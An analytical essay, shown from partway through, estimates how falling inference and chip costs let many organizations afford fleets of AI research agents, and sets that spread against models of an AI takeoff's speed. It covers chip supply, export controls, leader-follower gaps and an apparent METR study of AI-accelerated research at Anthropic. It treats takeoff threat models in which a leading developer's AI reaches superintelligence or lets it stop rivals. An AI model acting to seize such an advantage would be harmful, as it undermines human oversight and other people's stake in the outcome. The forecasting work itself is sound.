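| 20% | 8.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 50% | 11.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 80% | 13.6 years | 3.2 years |

In the first column, even a 5% share doubles the wait. The waits in the second column are shorter, and the gap between the columns makes how fast experiment costs fall a bigger unknown than how fast inference costs fall. If the experiments come on top of the $4.4 billion and make up 80% of the total, the first bill is $22 billion and the wait is 4.7 years even at a factor of 3.

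Most organizations wouldn't wait that long, because they can start with fewer experiments. An organization with $100 million could spend half of it on the agents' inference, which would cost $50 million after 21 months. That is only 3 months later than if it spent the whole budget on inference. The other half would rent about 2,400 H100s, or one for every four agents. METR's agents in the NanoGPT contest had 32 each. Even if that was more than they needed, an agent with a quarter of a chip would have to choose its experiments carefully or work on much smaller models.

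### Are there enough chips?

If 220 organizations all wanted a fleet at the start, together they would need 1.2 to 2.4 million GB300s for a model like Fable 5. That is 4% to 7% of the roughly 33 million GB300-equivalents that Li and Bye's figures imply. It is a lot to find at short notice, but physically possible.

Once the price has fallen 44-fold, far fewer chips are needed. At $5 an hour, $100 million rents at most 2,300 GB300s for a year, so 220 such budgets could pay for about 500,000, or 1.5% of the total. Organizations that buy tokens instead would pay for fewer chips, because part of the price is the seller's margin. With a model as light as DeepSeek V4 Pro, all 220 fleets together would need 38,000 chips.

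On H200s, 220 fleets running V4 Pro would need almost 1.6 million chips, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had made only about 2 million by the start of 2026. Older chips would therefore not be enough, and the spread depends on newer chips reaching ordinary customers.

Experiments could exhaust the supply of chips. At METR's figure of 32 H100s per agent, 220 fleets would need 70 million H100s. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grew at the same rate, it would pass 70 million around the middle of 2027, but the 220 fleets would then need every chip in the world.

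Manufacturers can't easily speed this up. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic chips, but over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. Factories could have made many more processors, but memory and packaging were in short supply.

The largest buyers have also reserved capacity years ahead. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion on computing, of which $69.8 billion is due in the year from September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The 220 organizations with $100 million each would together spend $22 billion, less than a third of what Anthropic owes that year.

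### Rents rose in 2026

Chip rents usually fall as chips age, but in early 2026 they went up. The hourly rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*, and chips for rent without a contract sold out. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to demand for Claude, wider use of open models and new money raised by AI companies.

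The market was still tight in the third quarter. Anthropic spent $5 billion, about half of its computing bill for the quarter, on short-term computing at higher prices. This was the main reason its profit margin fell.

A longer series, Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, shows a more mixed pattern in listed prices at 75 providers from October 2024 to November 2026. The median hourly price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest chips and from $1.35 to $1.60 for the group that includes the H100 and H200, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for the oldest group. The rise for the newest chips exaggerates the shortage, because that group includes the B300, which nobody could rent in October 2024. Customers in 2026 were paying more per hour for a much better chip. The smaller rise for the H100 group is better evidence of scarcity, since those chips had not improved.

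Higher chip rents slow the fall in the price of AI at a fixed level of capability, but don't stop it. With only the algorithmic gain of 3.2-fold a year, the bill would take 39 months to fall from $4.4 billion to $100 million. The effect is worse for experiments, because the factor of 1.3 a year assumes that chips keep getting cheaper for the work they do. If rents rise as fast as chips improve, that factor is 1 and experiments get no cheaper.

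### Limits that money does not remove

Some organizations can't legally buy the chips at any price. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

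In January 2026, a new US rule allowed exports of H200s to China of up to half the number sold in the United States, which could mean about a million chips. The Chinese government then held many of them back. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without approval for import, while several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. At AgentPerf's rate of 1.4 agents per chip, 10,000 H200s could run 14,000 V4 Pro agents. A model like Fable 5 needs more chips per agent than V4 Pro. If the ratio is the same on H200s as on GB300s, 10,000 H200s could run only 200 to 450 of its agents.

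Export controls also have gaps. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad. The controls therefore probably only reduce the number of Chinese fleets and make them more expensive. They most restrict experiments and the largest models. Organizations can avoid much of the restriction by using a small, efficient open-weight model.

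A seller can also refuse a customer, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.1, a restricted version of the model it sells openly as Fable 5.1. But refusal is hard to enforce. Anthropic estimates, according to Sacra, that customers who broke its terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, enough for about twenty budgets of $100 million. The estimate covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many of these customers Anthropic would have refused at the start.

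Skilled staff may be the tightest limit for a small organization. A fleet of 10,000 agents running day and night does 30,000 eight-hour workdays of work each day. OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in August, and at that ratio the fleet would need almost 10,000 researchers to direct it. This is an upper bound, because agents that can do a researcher's job will need much less direction. But even a team of 100 people at $150 an hour costs $30 million a year, close to a third of a $100 million budget, and their wages won't fall 13-fold a year. Organizations without such a team would have to compete with the leading laboratories to hire from the same small group of people.

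## Whether cheaper inference narrows the leaders' advantage

On the middle path, about 220 organizations can afford 10,000 research agents 18 months after such agents first go on sale. By then the leading laboratories also get far more for their money, so an organization that reaches today's level may be no closer to the leaders than before.

### Two effects of falling costs

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. They wrote about the cost of training, but the logic also applies to running agents. An investment of i dollars buys an amount of computing b, which produces performance p:

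b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b)

As hardware and algorithms improve, achieving the same performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same money also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. So when an advance lets a small organization match the previous record, a large one can usually use it to set a new record.

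Suppose each tenfold increase in computing adds one point of performance, and costs fall 13-fold a year, which adds 1.1 points a year for everyone. A follower that spends $100 million a year starts 2.6 points behind a leader that spends $40 billion. The follower reaches the leader's starting level after 28 months, but by then the leader has also gained 2.6 points. If costs fell only 5-fold a year, reaching that level would take 45 months. A faster fall in costs therefore shortens the follower's delay but doesn't change the gap in performance.

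Pilz and colleagues first assume that every organization's spending stays constant, that all organizations benefit equally from new efficiencies, and that each can use only the models it trains itself. They later relax each of these assumptions.

Assuming constant spending understates the leaders' advantage. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is growing 3-fold a year. If the leader's budget grew 4-fold a year and the follower's grew 50% a year, the leader would go from spending 400 times as much as the follower to more than 2,800 times as much in two years. The leader would then be spending $640 billion a year, so growth at that rate can't last long.

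Equal access to new methods is also doubtful, because leading developers have become more secretive. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training data in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. How much this secrecy helps a leader depends on whether followers eventually learn its methods. If algorithms cut costs 3.2-fold a year and each method reaches followers after six months, the leader has a constant extra advantage of √3.2, or 1.8-fold. If some methods never reach followers, its advantage keeps growing. Pilz and colleagues add that a leader could use its best models as automated researchers to further improve its efficiency.

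The third assumption understates what followers can do, because they can buy access to a model, download its weights or steal them. A follower that does so avoids the cost of training and can run agents as good as those the model's developer has released.

### A 400-fold difference in agents

The leader in the example spends about what Anthropic does. If each organization spent its whole budget on agents, starting at $50 an hour, and prices followed the middle path, they could run these fleets:

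| Time since agents went on sale | Follower, $100 million | Leader, $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 228 | 91,000 |
| 1 year | 2,970 | 1.2 million |
| 2 years | 38,600 | 15.4 million |

The 13-fold price fall multiplies the number of agents each can run by 13, so the leader still has 400 times as many. After 18 months, when the follower reaches 10,000 agents, the leader can afford 4 million. The leader can also rent 400 times as many chips for experiments, so the need for experiments doesn't narrow the gap.

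### When the ratio matters less

A leader with 400 times as many agents won't necessarily make 400 times as much progress, because many of the agents may try the same ideas. A common way to model this is to make progress proportional to the number of agents raised to a power λ below 1.

| λ | Leader's progress relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 400x |
| 0.5 | 20x |
| 0.2 | 3.3x |
| 0.1 | 1.8x |

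Nobody knows λ for AI research, or whether a small fleet speeds up research much. But in this formula, cheaper inference doesn't change the leader's relative advantage.

That can happen only if the returns to adding agents level off. Suppose a problem has a limited stock of improvements and N agents find a share 1 − e^(−N/1000) of them in a year. With the fleets above, the follower would find 20% at the starting price and the leader nearly all. At prices a year later, the follower would find 95%. METR's agents showed a similar pattern in the NanoGPT speedrun, where repeated runs soon stopped helping. But AI research keeps producing new problems, and the leader can exhaust each new stock of improvements first.

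Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that returns to training computation diminish so strongly that even developers whose spending grows exponentially faster will eventually have little advantage. Fogelson, Brown and the same three researchers (2026) qualify this in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, where they show that whether the leader's advantage disappears depends on how one measures performance. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between the leader and others eventually shrinks to zero even when the leader's computing grows exponentially faster. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, but a measure that has no limit and grows reasonably regularly is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing.

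The same pair of agents can therefore appear to converge or not. If an agent makes an error on each step with probability ε, and any error ruins the task, the longest task it completes with probability q has

n = ln(q) / ln(1 − ε)

steps. In the table, the leader's agent makes a tenth as many errors as the follower's, and both later become ten times more reliable.

| | Errors per step | Success on a 10-step task | Longest task at 50% success |
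|---|---|---|---|
| Follower, now | 1% | 90.4% | 69 steps |
| Leader, now | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Follower, later | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Leader, later | 0.01% | 99.9% | 6,931 steps |

The gap on the short task shrinks from almost 9 points to less than 1, but the leader can still complete tasks ten times as long. The leader's advantage therefore still matters to an organization that wants to finish a year-long research project, though not to one that only needs to do short tasks reliably.

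Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training computation. At that rate, 400 times as much would cut errors about 2.5-fold, so the leader's agents could complete tasks about 2.5 times as long. That is a modest return on a very large difference in spending, but it covers only the quality of one model. They do not address what happens when the richer side uses its money to run a larger fleet of agents and do more tasks.

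Many uses need only a fixed level of ability. GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox whether or not a closed model could do it better, and a company that wants its agents to make an existing product cheaper doesn't need the best agents. In contests where only rank counts, narrowing the gap may not help those who are behind. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a trader with a tiny speed advantage can take most of the profit. A race to be first to a new AI method may work the same way.

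Publishing research can help followers more than either diminishing returns or a fixed threshold. If 220 organizations with $100 million each published everything and avoided duplicating work, they would have $22 billion of research to draw on, more than half of the leader's $40 billion. The leader could read their papers too, which would give it $62 billion of research, but that is only 2.8 times what each follower would have, compared with 400 times if nobody published. Real organizations would coordinate much less well, particularly if they compete for customers.

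### The newest models get more expensive

Followers also have to decide which model to run. Gundlach and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold each year, even as the cost of achieving a given score fell. Developers turned to larger models and longer reasoning, which added more to the cost than better methods and chips saved.

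Their regressions show how much of the improvement came with higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, record scores rose 48% faster than scores at a constant cost, measured on the logit scale. A score of 50% would rise to 73% after a year at the record pace, compared with 66% at constant cost. The difference was much smaller for software engineering (12%) and competition mathematics (14%). On the mathematics test, a model that cost 10 cents to run matched the score a $1 model had reached about three months earlier. These comparisons are rough because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark.

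Suppose the cost of an agent running the newest model rises 3-fold a year, the low end of the range. The follower with $100 million then has a choice:

| Time | Agents at the starting level | Agents running the newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 228 | 228 |
| 1 year | 2,970 | 76 |
| 2 years | 38,600 | 25 |

After two years the leader could still run 10,000 agents on the newest model. At the high-end rate of 18-fold a year, the leader could run about 280 and the follower couldn't run even one. A constant ratio is therefore worse for the follower when the newest agents are expensive, because the number it can run can become too small to be useful.

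However, the table may exaggerate the problem. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates paying more for the same work from paying for larger tasks. A benchmark's questions stay the same, so if it costs more to run, the same work has become more expensive. But an agent that costs three times as much per hour and does three times as much work in that hour costs no more per unit of work. The LessWrong reply to Ord found no rise in agents' costs relative to the human labor they replace, which suggests that larger tasks explain much of the increase outside fixed benchmarks.

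High initial prices also don't last, as Epoch AI points out in its reply to Ord. Followers will eventually be able to afford today's newest model, but by then the leader will probably have a better one.

### Ord's argument about inference and power

The leader can also spend its money on making each agent think for longer. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that richer users get better answers when performance depends on computing at the time of use. For a while, the richest users had the same AI as everyone else, but OpenAI then began charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference.

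Ord suggests a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference counts as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. By this rule, a leader that used 400 times as much inference as the follower on one problem would get the benefit of 66 times as much pre-training (400^0.7). It could instead use 100 times as much inference per agent as the follower and run four times as many agents.

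This would make open weights less effective at narrowing the gap between organizations, because an organization that downloads or steals a model still has to pay to run it. Ord's revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), says more cautiously that the importance of open weights would fall "somewhat". It notes that gains often level off after inference has grown by a few factors of ten. A small organization can also concentrate its money on a few problems, where it may match a leader that spreads its computing over thousands.

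The argument is stronger if the leader uses the extra inference to train its next model. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's system for the board game Go. It searched through thousands of continuations to choose better moves than its neural network could suggest alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and repeated the process with the improved network. A laboratory that could do the same for research would turn its larger computing budget into a better model, and followers couldn't buy that model if the laboratory kept it in-house.

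Ord also suggests that smaller sellers of AI services might benefit if AI becomes expensive to run for every customer. Software companies usually have high development costs and very low costs per customer, which favors a few large sellers. Higher costs per customer would weaken large sellers' advantage, but they wouldn't give smaller firms the leader's computing power for research.

### Copying, leaks and customers

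The 400-fold ratio may greatly overstate the leaders' advantage, because a follower doesn't have to repeat everything the leader did. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a developer with little computing power to keep up: improving algorithms and data faster than the leaders, replicating their innovations, and training on their models' outputs. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on at least some benchmarks with a fraction of the training computation.

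Copying costs less than leading because the follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed attempts. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 accounted for only about a tenth of its spending on research computing. A follower that knew exactly what had worked could skip much of the rest. A tenfold saving would cut the effective ratio from 400 to 40.

Unpublished efficiency gains also spread to other organizations. Pilz and colleagues think this now happens mainly when employees change companies. Other researchers discover the same methods independently, and competitors or governments may steal them. A leader can protect a file of model weights more easily than an idea that hundreds of its staff understand.

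Leaders also can't use all their computing for research, because they need revenue to pay for it and must use some of it to serve customers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 and had revenue of $11.6 billion. Computing therefore took 48% of revenue, and the share reached 58% in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). If 90% of the $40 billion went to serving customers, the leader would have $4 billion for research, or 40 times the follower's budget.

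With both adjustments, the ratio falls from 400 to 4. This case favors followers, but the record of open models makes it hard to dismiss. If the effective spending needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls 13-fold a year, open models' lag of 6 to 8 months implies a gap of only 3.6- to 5.5-fold. The match with the adjusted ratio is partly luck, since 13 is a rate for inference prices and the developers of the best open models probably spend far more than $100 million a year. Still, at that rate, a 400-fold gap with no copying would put followers more than two years behind.

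Followers' advantages would be weakest when leaders have the most reason to keep their work to themselves, since followers can't copy a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use. A leader can also move computing from customers to research if research becomes more valuable than sales. Raising research's share of its computing from 10% to 50% would multiply its research computing by five and leave less capacity for customers, which could raise the prices that followers pay. A leader also runs its own agents at cost, so if half of the list price is profit, it gets twice as many agents per dollar as a follower that buys tokens.

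Copying has probably kept followers much closer to the leaders than their budgets alone would have. But this happened when leaders were selling most of their best models, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if they kept an automated researcher in-house. Falling inference prices alone would not close the gap in that case, because they would help the leader as much as the follower.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

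The most useful experiment would give the same unsolved research problems to one fleet of 100 agents and another of 10,000, with the same model and the same number of chips per agent. If the larger fleet made twice as much progress, λ would be 0.15, and an organization with 400 times as many agents as a rival would make only about 2.5 times as much progress. If the larger fleet made 30 times as much, λ would be 0.74, and the same organization would make about 84 times as much progress as its rival. The problems would have to be large enough that the larger fleet would not run out of easy improvements, as METR's agents seem to have done.

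The restrictions on distillation provide a natural experiment on how much open models depend on copying closed ones. If open models' lag grows well beyond the usual 6 to 8 months during 2027, copying was probably a large part of how they kept up. If the lag stays the same, their developers' own research and published methods mattered more. Evaluators should compare open and closed models on private tests with long tasks. They should report the longest task each model can complete as well as its success rate, since success rates can converge while one model can still complete longer tasks than the other.

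Data from inside the laboratories would also help. Their actual split of computing between customers and research would replace the guess of 90%, and the dates they began using each new method internally would show how long outsiders took to find it. If that delay stays at a few months while the leaders automate their research, followers have a good chance of keeping up. If it lengthens, the ratio of computing budgets understates the leaders' advantage.

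## Setting the spread against the speed of a takeoff

About 220 organizations can afford a fleet of 10,000 agents 13 to 28 months after capable agents go on sale, depending on how prices fall. If the agents go on sale 3 months after a leading laboratory first has them, these organizations can afford their fleets 16 to 31 months after the laboratory first has the agents. If this access lag is 18 months, the range is 31 to 46 months. Forecasts of how long a takeoff would last vary even more widely than these estimates.

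OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it meets that target, the middle path would give the 220 organizations fleets by December 2029 with the short lag and by March 2031 with the long lag.

### Where a takeoff starts and ends

A takeoff starts when AI makes AI progress much faster, but definitions of "much" vary. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold of capabilities advancing twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. The company said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. If so, a takeoff by that definition began in 2026, before anyone had an automated researcher.

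A later starting point is the day a leading laboratory can automate its research, which is when the access lag begins. The third and latest is the day progress reaches ten times its old pace, which might come years later if experiments hold progress back. The next table applies all three definitions to a two-year takeoff. In each case, the 220 organizations get their fleets in month 21, the result for the middle path with the short lag. The first and last starting dates are made up.

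| The takeoff starts when | Start | End | The 220 organizations arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first doubles the pace of progress | 12 months before the automated researcher | Month 12 | After |
| A laboratory has an automated researcher | Month 0 | Month 24 | During |
| Progress reaches ten times its old pace | Month 24 | Month 48 | Before |

The end of a takeoff matters more than the start, because it determines whether organizations that automate AI research late can still affect the outcome. *AI 2027* ends its takeoff at superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at almost everything. The outcome could be settled earlier, for example if the leader becomes able to stop its rivals from catching up. If that happened 15 months into a two-year takeoff, an organization that automated AI research in month 21 would be too late to affect the outcome, even though progress was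 still accelerating.

From here on, a takeoff starts with the automated researcher and ends with superintelligence.

### Research effort against rising difficulty

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, asks whether better software alone could drive a takeoff while the supply of chips stays fixed. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Forethought's Tom Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

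The loop has to outrun the growing difficulty of finding improvements. A simple version of the model uses a number r, which says how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the previous one. If AI does all the research and twice as good software supplies twice as much labor, the time for each doubling changes by a factor of

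2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table covers ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, and assumes that the first takes two months. Nobody knows how much improvement superintelligence would take, so the table is only a way to compare values of r.

| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
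| 0.7 | 1.35x | 8.9 years |
| 1 | 1x | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89x | 13 months |
| 2 | 0.71x | 7 months |

Across plausible values of r, a takeoff could therefore last anywhere from about half a year to nearly a decade. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that a software takeoff would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

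### How experiments could slow the loop

The table leaves out the computing power that researchers need to test ideas. Suppose research effort is the square root of labor times the square root of computing power for experiments, an assumption Cotra also uses. Ten times as much labor on the same chips then gives only 3.2 times as much effort. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if r is above 2. With r at 1.2, ten doublings take almost six years instead of 13 months.

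Some economists expect a tighter limit, because labor may be a poor substitute for experiments. If effort equals 2 / (1/labor + 1/computing), with both starting at 1, increasing labor alone tenfold multiplies effort by about 1.8. Even unlimited labor could at most double effort.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labor can replace computing power, using data from four AI developers. Labor replaced it easily in one version of their estimate but hardly at all in another, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier. Much therefore depends on whether researchers can test ideas on small models and trust the results to hold for large ones.

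Some algorithmic improvements barely show up on small models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design cuts training costs by 10% at one scale and makes training four times as efficient at a scale 100,000 times larger. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would miss some of these gains. Davidson expects this to have little effect on a takeoff, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, which is too short a time for larger training runs to inflate the measurements much. He asks companies to publish the data that would test this guess.

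Evidence from small models suggests slower progress than the rates companies report. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the published training methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew 44 times in six years, or about 1.9 times a year. The experiment would have missed gains that appear only at large scale and any that companies kept secret. But if progress comes mainly from better data, research agents will speed it up only as far as they can produce or select better data.

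### A scenario of about a year

In *AI 2027*, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence follows within about a year. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, estimated how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work. It assumed that algorithms would improve about 5 times as fast with the superhuman coder and 25 times as fast with a superhuman researcher. At 25 times the speed, a step that would take people ten years takes less than five months.

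The result is sensitive to the speed-up because the calculation divides by it. If chips for experiments limited the superhuman researcher to a fivefold speed-up, the same step would take two years.

The group's later model, from December 2025, represents the research process in more detail. After AI has automated coding, further acceleration depends largely on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Better taste gets more progress from the same chips, so it can partly make up for a shortage of them. Without more chips, the takeoff continues to speed up only if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. The later model also placed automated coding a few years later than the scenario did, largely because it predicted less help from AI before full automation, a prediction that now looks too cautious.

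### How much AI sped up Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check that share, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

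The result also depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, calculates how much help researchers must be getting. Capabilities grow through more training computation and better algorithms. If each normally supplies half the growth and computation keeps its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double, or 2.5 times as fast if they normally supply two thirds. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3. Under the square-root rule for experiments, that requires 4 to 9 times as much labor. She raises this to roughly 10 because the easiest improvements are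 gone. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

Cotra writes that if that acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline and notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

The acceleration may instead have a one-time cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful answers). Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same one-time benefit later. If so, Anthropic's pace should now stay level, whereas a growing contribution from AI should keep raising it.

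One new score is weak evidence of further acceleration. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index in November, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169 and above the previous trend, according to Stewart. But Epoch AI found no acceleration on an index made from WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress may be concentrated in the kinds of work developers train for.

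Davidson thinks either explanation should raise estimates of how strong the feedback loop is. If AI labor caused the acceleration, a moderate gain in ability supplied a lot of extra research. If reinforcement learning caused it, research effort produced more progress than he had assumed. He also concludes that a doubling in speed rules out the strictest views of the experiment bottleneck, though a bottleneck could still appear a little later. Anthropic's supply of chips was also growing quickly throughout, so the study provides little evidence about a takeoff with a fixed supply.

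### OpenAI's loss record

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports the company's losses since GPT-3.5. They fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and then to about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If the figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

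In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR fitted two straight lines to this record and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

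A sevenfold change in loss does not mean ability is growing seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, despite nearly three years of progress between them. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning.

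The loss broke from its trend, but the indexes of ability did not. METR hypothesizes that this happened because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The timing also has an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described its model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI could then have used computing power that it couldn't use well before. A backlog like that can produce a sharp break without help from AI, but the effect ends once the backlog is used up.

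Toby Ord raised the further concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact, partly because OpenAI measured the loss on its own code and newer models train on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and other material, and found that the choice of text made little difference. The drop is therefore probably real, but gw's explanation fits the timing of the drop well enough that the record is only weak evidence for a takeoff.

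### Naam's case against a runaway loop

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam expects very fast progress but no sudden explosion. In September 2026, he estimated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

On the simplest reading, a loop five times too weak to sustain itself turns each gain into a further gain a fifth as large. An initial improvement of 1 then adds 0.2, then 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.25. If the loop is ten times too weak, the total is about 1.11. AI would help improve AI in both cases, but the effect would die out.

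Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that ideas get harder to find, and that each year's progress has required exponentially more resources. Better AI may be needed just to maintain the current pace of progress. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration.

METR's study and OpenAI's loss record, both published within the following two months, weaken that last point, but Cotra's figures partly support the other points. If ten times as much labor only doubled overall progress, returns to labor are diminishing steeply. Davidson would answer that the loop can work even if each unit of labor adds little, as long as a small gain in ability supplies many more units.

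The disagreement should narrow during 2027. If Anthropic's pace continues to rise while its computing power grows at the usual rate, the loop is probably stronger than Naam estimates. If the pace stays at about twice its old level, his view and nostalgebraist's will both look more plausible. Naam says that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

### Who arrives in time

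The comparison below covers takeoffs of six months, two years, and more than five years. The six-month takeoff requires strong returns and little delay from experiments. Each row adds the access lag to the time until 220 organizations can afford the fleet.

| Price path and access lag | Fleets arrive | Takeoff of 6 months | Takeoff of 2 years | Takeoff of over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast then slowing, 3 months | Month 16 | After | During | During |
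| Middle, 3 months | Month 21 | After | During | During |
| Slow, 3 months | Month 31 | After | After | During |
| Fast then slowing, 18 months | Month 31 | After | After | During |
| Middle, 18 months | Month 36 | After | After | During |
| Slow, 18 months | Month 46 | After | After | During |

No cell says "before", because the takeoff and the access lag start on the same day.

Even the smaller groups of organizations would be too late for a six-month takeoff. About 22 organizations could spend $1 billion a year, and with the short lag they would get their fleets after 7 to 14 months. In a two-year takeoff, the same 22 would have their fleets with 10 to 17 months left.

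The access lag changes the answer only in the two-year column. The three long-lag entries in that column may be too pessimistic, because prices can keep falling while outsiders wait. If the price starts to fall after the six-month internal head start, the fleets arrive in month 19 on the fast path, during the takeoff, and in month 24 on the middle path, just as the takeoff ends.

The cost of experiments delays the spread. If experiments make up half of the first bill and their cost falls threefold each year, the middle path takes 34 months instead of 18. With the short lag, the fleets then arrive in month 37, well after a two-year takeoff. If experiments get cheaper only through better chips, the wait is almost 12 years, and hundreds of organizations could miss even a takeoff of five or ten years unless they started with fewer experiments.

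A shortage of computing power for experiments slows the leader's takeoff, which gives other organizations more time, but it also makes their research programs more expensive.

### How the takeoff changes the wait

So far, we have assumed that prices fall at the same rate whether or not a takeoff is under way. But research agents can write faster serving software and train smaller models, so a takeoff should speed up the algorithmic part of the decline.

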